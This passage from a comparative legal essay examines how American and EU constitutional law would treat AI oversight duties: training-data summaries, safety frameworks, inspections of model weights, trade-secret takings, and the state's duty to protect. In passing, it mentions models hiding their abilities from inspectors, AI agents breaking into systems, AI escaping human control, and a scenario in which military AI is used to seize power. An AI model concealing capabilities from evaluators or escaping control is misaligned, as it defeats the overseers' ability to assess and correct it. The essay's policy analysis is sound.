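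A developer would mostly rely on the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The First protects speech, which limits duties to publish. The Fourth forbids unreasonable searches, which limits inspections. The Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property, and trade secrets can count as property. American courts give almost no protection to a general freedom to run a business, which Amazon invoked in Luxembourg. Since the late 1930s they have upheld economic regulation if lawmakers could have had any rational reason for it.

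### Levels of scrutiny and stages of proportionality

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default when a law regulates speech because of its content, as laws that tell a company what to publish usually do. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit quotes the usual test, under which the law must further "a compelling state interest by the least restrictive means available". Few laws pass, although the same court has remarked that the Supreme Court does not always seem to apply the test with equal rigour.

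Commercial speech gets less protection. Under the intermediate scrutiny set out in *Central Hudson* (1980), a law restricting it must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. In that case, New York had banned electricity companies from promoting the use of electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for appliances that would have saved energy. The Court explained in 1989 that "no more extensive than necessary" requires a reasonable fit, not the least restrictive means.

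The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985). Under it, a state may require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

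| Stage of proportionality review | *Zauderer* (deferential) | *Central Hudson* (intermediate) | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Substantial interest | Substantial interest | Compelling interest |
| Suitability | Reasonable relation to the interest | Law directly advances the interest | Law actually furthers the interest |
| Necessity | No undue burden | Reasonable fit | Least restrictive means |
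| Balancing in the strict sense | Partly, through "unduly burdensome" | None | None |

In Alexy's formula, the severity of the interference is the denominator, so a light interference favours the state. Strict scrutiny has no equivalent term. If the state could have achieved its aim without compelling speech, a duty to post one paragraph on a website fails just as a duty to publish a hundred-page report would.

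American judges still weigh interests, but mostly when they choose the category. They have more reason to call a duty commercial speech if they think it harmless than if they find it offensive. Defenders of fixed categories can reply that they stop courts from overriding a right whenever the public benefit looks large, which was Habermas's worry about balancing. But lawyers end up arguing over definitions, and the size of the burden, which may matter most, gets little attention.

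### Compelled speech since 2018

Until 2018, courts usually reviewed factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law on crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. It added that California could have run its own advertising campaign. Justice Breyer warned in dissent that almost every disclosure law makes someone convey a particular message, so the ruling put ordinary consumer protection in doubt. The majority answered that it did not question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures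 about commercial products".

Lower courts have disagreed since then about what makes a fact controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a city's warning about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Judges later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in fried food, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientific uncertainty can make a required statement controversial and raise the level of scrutiny in an American speech case, whereas in Pfizer's case it gave the European authorities a reason to take precautions.

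In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two reporting requirements that California had placed on technology companies. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social networks report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and similar material. The judges suggested that California could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies, but the reports also made companies address politically fraught topics that the state had chosen. *NetChoice v. Bonta*, brought by a trade association of internet companies, concerned reports on the risks that online services pose to children. The court objected that companies had to give opinions on what was harmful, and thought California could have encouraged them to offer filters instead.

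Companies had to give the reports on children to the attorney general on request, and the law kept them confidential. The court still treated the reports as compelled speech. Confidentiality counts in a duty's favour under proportionality review, but it does not by itself lower the level of scrutiny in American speech law.

The Ninth Circuit has continued in this direction. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (October 2026), Judge Tallman upheld an order blocking a law that protected workers who skip meetings where their employer gives its opinion on religion or politics. California regarded the law as a rule about employment, but the court applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on what the employer talked about.

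### The climate disclosure ruling

The closest precedent for the AI laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups had challenged two climate laws from 2023 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters). SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

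A majority of the Ninth Circuit panel let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges' reasoning that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". The court applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. It blocked the duty to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain because companies would have to collect other firms' data or rely on estimates, and the link to investors' decisions was too weak.

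The court also blocked all of SB 261. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges distinguished reports of past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. They regarded the predictions as value-laden judgements on a contested political subject and applied strict scrutiny. The law failed that test because California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

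A European judge would find it strange to offer a limit on emissions as an alternative to a reporting duty, because the limit intrudes much further into a business. The American court compared only burdens on speech, and a limit on emissions imposes none. A legislature whose reporting law is struck down may therefore be free to pass a harsher law that limits emissions directly.

The ruling is preliminary, and the district judge still has to decide whether SB 253 can stand without the part on supply chains. The parties had until about 23 November to request a rehearing by a larger panel. For now, the decision binds later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit, including the one considering xAI's case.

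### *X.AI v. Bonta*

AB 2013 requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, but does not define how detailed it must be. The summary must cover the data's sources, size and legal status, how the data serve the system's purpose, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how and why it cleaned them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it trained on synthetic data, meaning data generated by a program. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, regardless of the developer's size. It contains no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

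xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In January it asked a federal court in California to block enforcement while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that developers compete to find data their rivals lack, so that a description of the data gives rivals a roadmap. It also argues that customers care how a model performs and not what went into it. On this account, the law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to obey.

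Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning on speech. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that the law's real purpose was to root out bias in training data, but the passage it relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute.

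Bernal then had to choose between the two standards for commercial speech. He was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether evidence would show that they help consumers very little, or that the law requires more than it needs to. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood of success that an injunction requires. He also found the law probably clear enough, since it lists what a summary must contain and xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

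The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court. xAI wants strict scrutiny. California's brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the summaries "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speech against the government, supports the state in this case. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public.

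At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A lawyer before the EU courts in Luxembourg could answer that it ends where the harm to the company outweighs the public's gain, but California's lawyer had to find the limit in the definition of commercial speech. That definition has no obvious boundary, because consumers might find almost any fact about a company useful.

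Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win but worries about the burden of repeated suits, in which courts may suspend and revive laws unpredictably.

California's position looks strong after *Sanchez*. Most of the twelve headings cover facts about the developer's own operations, as the emissions figures do. The copyright heading is probably the most vulnerable, because a developer that has copied billions of web pages cannot check the legal status of each. It would have to estimate, and the Ninth Circuit distrusted estimates about supply chains. Still, the developer holds the data itself, and for nearly every large model it would be true and sufficient to answer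 that some of the data is protected by copyright.

xAI's complaint about secrecy is also hard to reconcile with what companies have published. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, OpenAI's being particularly general. xAI has posted one too, which names broad groups such as public internet data. If California accepts summaries this vague, the law costs developers very little, but it also tells customers little, and *Central Hudson* requires the law to advance the state's interest directly. A demand for more detail would make the law more useful and its burden heavier. California has issued no guidance on the point.

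### Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The safety laws require more judgement from developers than AB 2013 does. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, secures its weights and responds to incidents. It must also publish a report with each new model. New York's RAISE Act closely follows this design. Courts in the Ninth Circuit would apply different levels of scrutiny to different items in these documents.

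| What the developer publishes | Kind of statement | Prospects after *Sanchez* |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses | Facts about a product | Safe |
| Safety framework | Description of the company's own policies | Fairly safe |
| Test results and the role of outside evaluators | Facts about its own operations | Fairly safe, if the state has evidence that publication helps |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Prediction about harm | Open to strict scrutiny |

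*X Corp.* supports the framework requirement because the judges saw little wrong with requiring companies to publish their existing policies. SB 53 also requires a developer to have such policies and follow them, but that part regulates conduct, and the First Amendment seldom limits regulation of conduct.

A developer challenging SB 53's risk assessment would compare it with SB 261, since both laws make a company predict harm from something that experts and politicians argue about. SB 53 even sets the terms of the prediction by defining catastrophic risk. The developer could add that most victims of a catastrophe would not be its customers, so the assessment has less to do with anyone's purchase than a summary of training data does.

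California can distinguish SB 53 from SB 261. SB 261 required companies to predict how politicians, courts and customers would react to climate change, while SB 53 requires developers to report what their own products can do, which they learn by testing. A report that a model gave testers real help with a pathogen is much closer to a product warning than to an opinion on climate policy. The distinction is weaker when a developer has to estimate the probability of a disaster, because no test measures that.

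If strict scrutiny applied, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would struggle to show that disclosure is the least restrictive means. xAI or any other developer would point to voluntary frameworks as an alternative. California could answer with its Legislature's finding that companies report inconsistently, but a court that wanted studies to justify emissions reports would want some here too. The developer could also argue that California should require the safety measures themselves. Few developers would welcome that much heavier burden, but American speech law treats it as less restrictive than compelled disclosure.

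New York's law might fare better in court than California's, even though the wording is identical. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has long read *Zauderer* more broadly than the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld Vermont's requirement to label lamps that contain mercury, although the labels were not meant to prevent deception. If the two courts disagreed about AI risk reports, the Supreme Court would have a reason to take the case.

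Lawmakers can lower the risk of a constitutional challenge by requiring developers to disclose facts, such as the tests they ran, the results, and the threshold at which they would have stopped the release. These facts give the public most of what it needs to judge a model. A requirement to "assess the catastrophic risk" is more open to challenge, and a developer can respond to it with a paragraph of reassurance.

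### Inspections and the federal bills

No American law yet gives the government hands-on access to models as the AI Act does. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

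The Fourth Amendment covers business premises, so officials normally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search them. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court made an exception for closely regulated industries. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, as state law allowed, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search but set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, it must need to inspect without a warrant, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion. The first two conditions resemble legitimate aim and necessity, and the third resembles the safeguards that European courts require.

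The Court has kept the exception narrow. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, on pain of up to six months in jail. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court disagreed by five votes to four. It said it had recognised only four such industries (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards), and that nothing about running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels therefore had to be given a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they could be penalised for refusing it.

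An AI developer would argue that its industry has hardly any rules, so nobody could have entered it expecting inspectors. The government would cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, in which the Court remarked that if only a long history of regulation could make an industry closely regulated, new industries such as nuclear power could never qualify, however dangerous they were. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 would help the government show a clear and significant risk. A court could reasonably rule for either side, and much would depend on how tightly Congress defined what the evaluators may do.

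Both precedents are hard to apply to evaluators who work inside a company all year, because a judge cannot be asked to review every conversation and file. Under the mining law in *Dewey*, inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order. The SAFE AI Act could similarly let developers dispute a particular request, such as one for the weights, without being fined before a judge rules. Evaluators could continue their other work in the meantime.

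Permanent access to a developer's premises may also count as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It exempted reasonable health and safety inspections that are a condition of a licence, provided the condition has a real connection to the purpose of the licence and a "rough proportionality" to the business's impact. American property law therefore has its own limited proportionality test. A law that made access a condition of a licence would fit this exemption better than one that created a stand-alone right of permanent access to a developer's offices.

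The MONITOR Act's approval requirement raises fewer Fourth Amendment problems, since the developer would apply and submit its model itself. As a restriction on selling a product, it would need only a rational basis, as drug approval does. Open-weight models could be different, because their developers publish files for anyone to study. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The analogy to model weights is imperfect, because people don't write weights or read them as prose. If courts accepted it, the government would have to justify something like a licence to publish, which American judges presume unconstitutional.

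### Trade secrets as property

Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency data on the health and environmental effects of its pesticides so that it could sell them. Congress later let the agency publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data.

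| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Taking if the agency revealed the secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, which the agency then had to protect | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Agency could publish | No; the company knew the terms |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the publication and could only claim compensation. A European court can annul a duty it finds disproportionate, but under this part of American law the government can proceed and pay compensation.

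The reasoning on notice resembles the Court of Justice's answer to Sky, and it weakens claims about models that developers train from now on. It leaves room for xAI's claim, because AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers systems released since January 2022. xAI first released its chatbot, Grok, in 2023, so it chose its early training data when California still protected that data unconditionally.

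Developers can also argue against the notice rule itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government defended a scheme that took part of farmers' raisin crops by saying that the farmers had accepted it when they chose to sell raisins. The Court refused to extend *Monsanto*, explaining that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". Selling ordinary goods is not a privilege that the state may grant in return for property. A model that can break into a power company seems closer to a pesticide than a chatbot that writes recipes does, so the distinction favours duties that concern dangerous capabilities over duties, like AB 2013's, that cover every generative system.

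How much a law makes public also matters. Massachusetts once required cigarette makers to list each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit found this an unconstitutional taking because publishing a full recipe would destroy the secret. The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), a challenge by drug makers to an Oregon law requiring them to explain certain price increases to the state. Oregon publishes what they report but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The court rejected the challenge to the law as a whole, treating the law as a regulation whose effects it had to assess, not as an automatic taking. A company could still sue over a particular secret.

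Disclosure in confidence is safer for the government because nothing has been taken until an official publishes the secret or passes it to a rival. But a promise of confidentiality binds the government, as it did for Monsanto's data from the 1970s. If Congress collected developers' test results in confidence and later decided to publish them, the government might owe compensation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly reduce the risk of takings claims by letting developers redact trade secrets from published documents, which makes it hard for them to claim that the state took those secrets.

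### Which test is harder for each duty

Duties that compel speech are harder for the government to defend under the American tests, while other duties are usually harder to defend under the European test. The table uses "harder" in the same sense.

| Duty | Harder test | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary of training data | American, slightly | The state needs evidence that the summary helps consumers; EU judges defer to the legislature |
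| Published risk assessment | American, clearly | Predictions may get strict scrutiny |
| Documents on request | European on substance, American on procedure | US agencies need no suspicion, but must go to court if a company refuses |
| Confidential incident report | European, slightly | Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in the US |
| Testing or audit by outside experts | European, slightly | A duty to hire someone is economic regulation in the US |
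| Hands-on access for officials | American on procedure, European on scope | Review before penalties, against a search for milder means |
| Approval before release | European, unless the weights are open | Open weights may count as speech |
| Access to users' conversations | European, clearly | Strict necessity and limits on storage |

The leading American case on document demands is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). A company must answer if the agency has authority, the demand is reasonably clear and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency may ask just to satisfy itself that the company obeys the law. The European Commission had to link its search terms for Facebook's files to suspected infringements, which no American court would have required for an agency's ordinary request. But the European Commission can fine a company that ignores its formal decision, and the company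 must sue to stop it. An American agency usually has to persuade a judge to enforce its demand first, so the company faces no penalty for silence in the meantime.

Incident reporting duties are only partly vulnerable to First Amendment challenge. After *NetChoice*, a developer could argue that even a confidential report is compelled speech. But a statement of what happened and when is about as factual as a disclosure can be, and California's rule requires little more. American law has no equivalent of *Orkem*. Since the early twentieth century, the Supreme Court has held that companies cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, so American authorities may demand admissions from a company that *Orkem* bars the Commission from demanding. Individual employees keep the privilege for their own testimony.

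American and European law differ most on hands-on access. In the United States, a court order under a clear statute demanding a copy of a model's weights might survive the Fourth Amendment, because judges reviewing an inspection do not have to consider whether visiting the developer's offices would have been enough. In Europe, the option of an office visit would probably defeat the demand. An American developer would have a better argument under the Fifth Amendment, that the government takes its most valuable property by holding a copy, though under *Monsanto* it might win only compensation.

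American law on users' privacy started from the idea that people give up their privacy in whatever they hand to a company, which is close to what Judge Stein said about ChatGPT users. The Supreme Court limited that idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding by five votes to four that police needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations. Chats reveal at least as much as locations, so a warrant requirement for reading a particular person's conversations seems likely to follow. But *Carpenter* concerned access to data, and the Court has set no general limit on laws that make companies store everyone's data, the issue the judges in Luxembourg began with.

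## Whether proportionality favours stronger oversight

Developers would use proportionality review to resist oversight, but supporters of oversight can use much of the same reasoning. They can argue that inspecting a model is less restrictive than banning it, that preventing a possible catastrophe matters more than protecting corporate secrecy, and that a state violates people's rights if it does too little to protect their lives. If they are right, inspection is the natural compromise between leaving developers alone and stopping them.

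### Inspection as the milder choice

Suppose the EU barred developers from releasing advanced models without official approval, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would in the United States. At the necessity stage, a developer could argue that the Commission would protect the public just as well by testing the model while customers use it. If the court agreed, the approval requirement would fail, but the developer's own argument would support inspection. That argument would be less convincing for a model that could do great damage within days, or for one with published weights, which nobody could recall.

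This reasoning works only when the state would otherwise ban something. A government cannot justify an inspection just because a ban would have been worse, since it could defend almost any measure by imagining a harsher one. The court asks whether something milder than inspection would be enough.

Opponents of stronger oversight can point to several alternatives. In 2025 Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, called most proposals for governing AI premature. He preferred technical defences and private governance to heavy regulation that might lock in bad rules. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he joined the company in 2026 to build a policy team. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses features built into AI chips that would help outsiders check how developers use the chips. It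 describes unrestricted government access to models as highly intrusive, and argues that designers can build protections against government misuse into the chips.

Supporters can answer that these measures would not work as well. A company can withdraw voluntary access, and a chip that verifies how much computing a training run used would show little about what the finished model can do. This answer is good when the authority wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, but much weaker when it wants to know whether a developer follows its own safety policy, because documents and interviews may be enough for that.

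Inspection may also burden the industry less than its critics assume. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, describe a perceived trade-off between government testing and rapid development, and argue that American dominance in AI will require breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing models. But even if testing benefits the whole industry, the inspected company bears the burden, and a court would weigh that company's rights.

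### Grave harm and disputed probability

The argument from catastrophe is that no amount of money, including the value of a trade secret, justifies a serious risk to millions of lives. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but say there is general agreement that the risk is not zero. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

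The Pfizer case showed that a risk above zero is not enough for the EU courts. The court required a thorough scientific assessment, and a survey of opinions is not one. Informed people also still disagree about the risks of AI. Ball, for instance, expects superintelligence fairly soon but does not regard AI escaping human control as the main concern.

Supporters of stronger oversight have a better case if they rely on a smaller danger with better evidence. On the three-grade scale of Alexy's weight formula, human extinction and a cyberattack that cripples a country's power supply both count as serious (4). If a court considers the evidence for extinction "not evidently false", that danger's weight is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The evidence for the cyberattack is at least plausible, since AI agents have already broken into real systems, so its weight is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The smaller danger therefore justifies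 twice as much interference.

The order reverses on the nine-grade scale, with extinction ranking above the cyberattack. If extinction is assigned 256 and the cyberattack 64, extinction scores 64 and the cyberattack 32. But a court that followed the Pfizer judgment might give extinction no weight unless someone connected it to what models have done, while the cyberattack would still count.

Supporters can also reply that inspection produces the evidence they lack. An authority could begin by requesting documents, which interferes little, and ask for more if they revealed a danger. Proportionality favours this escalation over heavy oversight from the start. By the same logic, the authority must ease off when repeated inspections find nothing. A court could not forever accept an official's objection that the model might be hiding its abilities, even though this is sometimes true, because then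 no result would ever entitle a developer to lighter treatment.

### When doing too little is unlawful

Under German constitutional law, basic rights forbid the state to harm people and oblige it to protect them from harm by others. The state must not interfere excessively with these rights, and the ban on insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*) sets the minimum protection it owes.

Two judgments on abortion did much to shape the rule. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, and held that the state must protect unborn life, by criminal law if nothing else is enough. Two dissenting judges objected that the majority had turned rights against the state into a reason for the state to punish people. In 1993, reviewing a later abortion law, the court adopted the term "ban on insufficient protection" and itself laid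 down transitional rules on counselling, going further than most courts have in telling a legislature what to enact.

The court was far more cautious about climate change. Young people in Germany, residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, and environmental associations challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. In its 2021 order, the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the state must protect life and health against climate change, and listed the ways in which it could breach this duty:

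- it takes no precautionary measures at all;
- its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the goal;
- its measures fall significantly short of the goal.

The judges found no breach. Two studies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only about 51% or 52%, but the government still had time to make up the difference. Because the science was uncertain, the court also gave the legislature more room to decide how much protection was enough. The judges in Pfizer's case had left the choice to politicians too, although there the authorities wanted to act despite the uncertainty, while here they were doing less than the complainants wanted.

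The court nevertheless held part of the law unconstitutional for a different reason. Emissions allowed before 2030 would use up most of what Germany could still emit, so people would later face drastic limits on how they live. The court ordered the legislature to set out the path after 2030 in more detail, and within months the government and parliament adopted stricter targets.

One could similarly argue that if governments neglect AI oversight now, a disaster may later force them to shut down models that everyone depends on. But the climate ruling relied on a known physical limit, since carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and only a limited amount more can be emitted without exceeding a given temperature. It also relied on an article of the German constitution that protects the natural foundations of life. Nobody can calculate a comparable limit for AI, and the constitution has no article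 on AI.

The EU's present rules for AI developers would almost certainly be sufficient under the court's three-part test. The court said that adapting to climate change without limiting it would be completely inadequate, so a state might fail the test if it prepared hospitals and power companies for AI attacks but did nothing about the models. A law that lets inspectors see a model's answers but not its weights would be much harder to challenge as insufficient.

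### Strasbourg's climate and pollution judgments

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found for the first time that a state had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change. An association of older Swiss women had argued that heatwaves endangered them in particular. The court held that Switzerland had breached their right to respect for private and family life because it had not calculated a national limit on emissions and had missed its own target for 2020.

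The judges gave states little freedom over whether to set adequate goals but a wide choice of means for reaching them, and they did not tell Switzerland how much to cut its emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court had gone further in the *Urgenda* case in 2019, when it upheld an order to reduce emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020, but it too left the government to choose the measures. If courts applied either approach to AI, they might require a government to have a credible plan for dangerous models, but the government could still choose between inspection, licensing and liability.

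Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented in the Swiss case, thought even this went too far. According to Strasbourg Observers (2024), he feared that courts are ill-equipped to judge whether states' climate policies comply. AI policy would be harder to judge, because in climate cases judges can at least consult an international scientific panel that reports agreed ranges.

The best precedent for supporters of AI oversight is probably *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, from January 2025. Criminal groups and companies had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades in an area of southern Italy where 2.9 million people live. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, explains that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life without requiring each resident to prove that pollution had caused a particular illness. Scientific uncertainty about the effects on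 one person did not remove the state's duty to protect them.

The court considered Italy's primary duty to be finding out which areas were polluted and with what. Italy also had to give residents timely information, but had kept some of the evidence secret until 2013. The court's notice, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), lists the remedies: a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. These resemble what people want from AI oversight and are unusually specific for a Strasbourg judgment. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, has recommended involving people from outside the Italian state in the monitoring and will return to the case in March 2027, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

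The analogy has limits. Italy had known about the dumping for about twenty years, cancer rates had risen, and the government did not dispute that the pollution harmed health. Nobody could yet show a comparable record of deaths from advanced AI models. A European claimant would also have trouble choosing whom to sue, because the EU is not a party to the Convention and its member states have given the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models.

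The duty to protect is more likely to help a government defend a rule than to make it adopt one. For example, if a developer objects to a rule on grounds of business confidentiality, the Commission can respond that the rule protects other people's right to life.

### Why necessity rarely raises a duty

At the necessity stage, judges compare a measure with milder ones but not with harsher ones. If the EU required only a one-page summary from each developer, a developer could argue that half a page would be enough. No stage of the test would lead a judge to order an inspection.

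EU lawyers strengthen rules with a different principle, *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it achieves its purpose. The European Commission's October 2026 study of the Code of Practice uses both *effet utile* and proportionality to interpret the Code. The Commission could use *effet utile* to argue that a duty to evaluate models implies access good enough for a serious evaluation, and a developer could use proportionality to limit that access. *Effet utile* only applies to existing rules, so it cannot create a duty that legislators left out.

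Deference has a similar effect. The General Court gave the legislature wide latitude in Amazon's case, and the climate judgments left the choice of means to governments. A legislature can probably choose anything from thorough inspections to almost none. Proportionality has more influence on an authority's individual demands than on the legislation itself.

### Proportionality as a reason to cut duties

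The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, show how legislators apply proportionality. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions. Most of the changes concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, rather than the general-purpose models behind them. The table compares the main changes with the reasons given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

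| Change | Effect | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products | Later duties | Standards and national authorities were not ready, which raised costs |
| Simpler registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk after all | Lighter duty | A "more proportionate" requirement |
| Companies must support AI literacy among staff, no longer ensure it | Lighter duty | One strict rule does not suit every company |
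| Relief for small companies extends to somewhat larger ones | Lighter duty | A "need for proportionality" |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent | New duty | A justified and proportionate interference |
| AI Office supervises more AI systems and may inspect companies' premises | Stronger oversight | Coherent supervision, with limits on the new powers |

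In most of these changes, proportionality is an argument for doing less, and its meaning differs from the one judges use. No court had found the original dates or forms disproportionate, and after Amazon's defeat it is hard to imagine one doing so. The legislators thought the duties cost too much for what they achieved. As a political argument, proportionality can therefore remove duties that would easily have survived in court.

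The regulation states that the cuts do not reduce the level of protection. That is doubtful for the delay, since people who apply for jobs or loans will go without the new safeguards for at least another sixteen months. A challenge under the German test would still fail, because postponing a law is very different from providing no protection at all.

The amendments also contain the best evidence that proportionality can accompany stronger oversight. The AI Office's new inspection powers cover systems such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but the regulation limits these powers. The office may not avoid the conditions on one power by relying on a more general one. Information gathered under the AI Act may be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The legislators presumably found it easier to grant the powers because they could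 limit them.

### Governments as a danger

Several writers fear that a government with access to the strongest models would itself be a threat, whereas both sides have so far treated the state as the protector. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, warns that governments will use such models for war, intelligence, surveillance and punishment, where checks on them are already weak. Forethought notes that an American executive order gives parts of the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. In the worst case Forethought describes, a commander uses military AI to seize a country.

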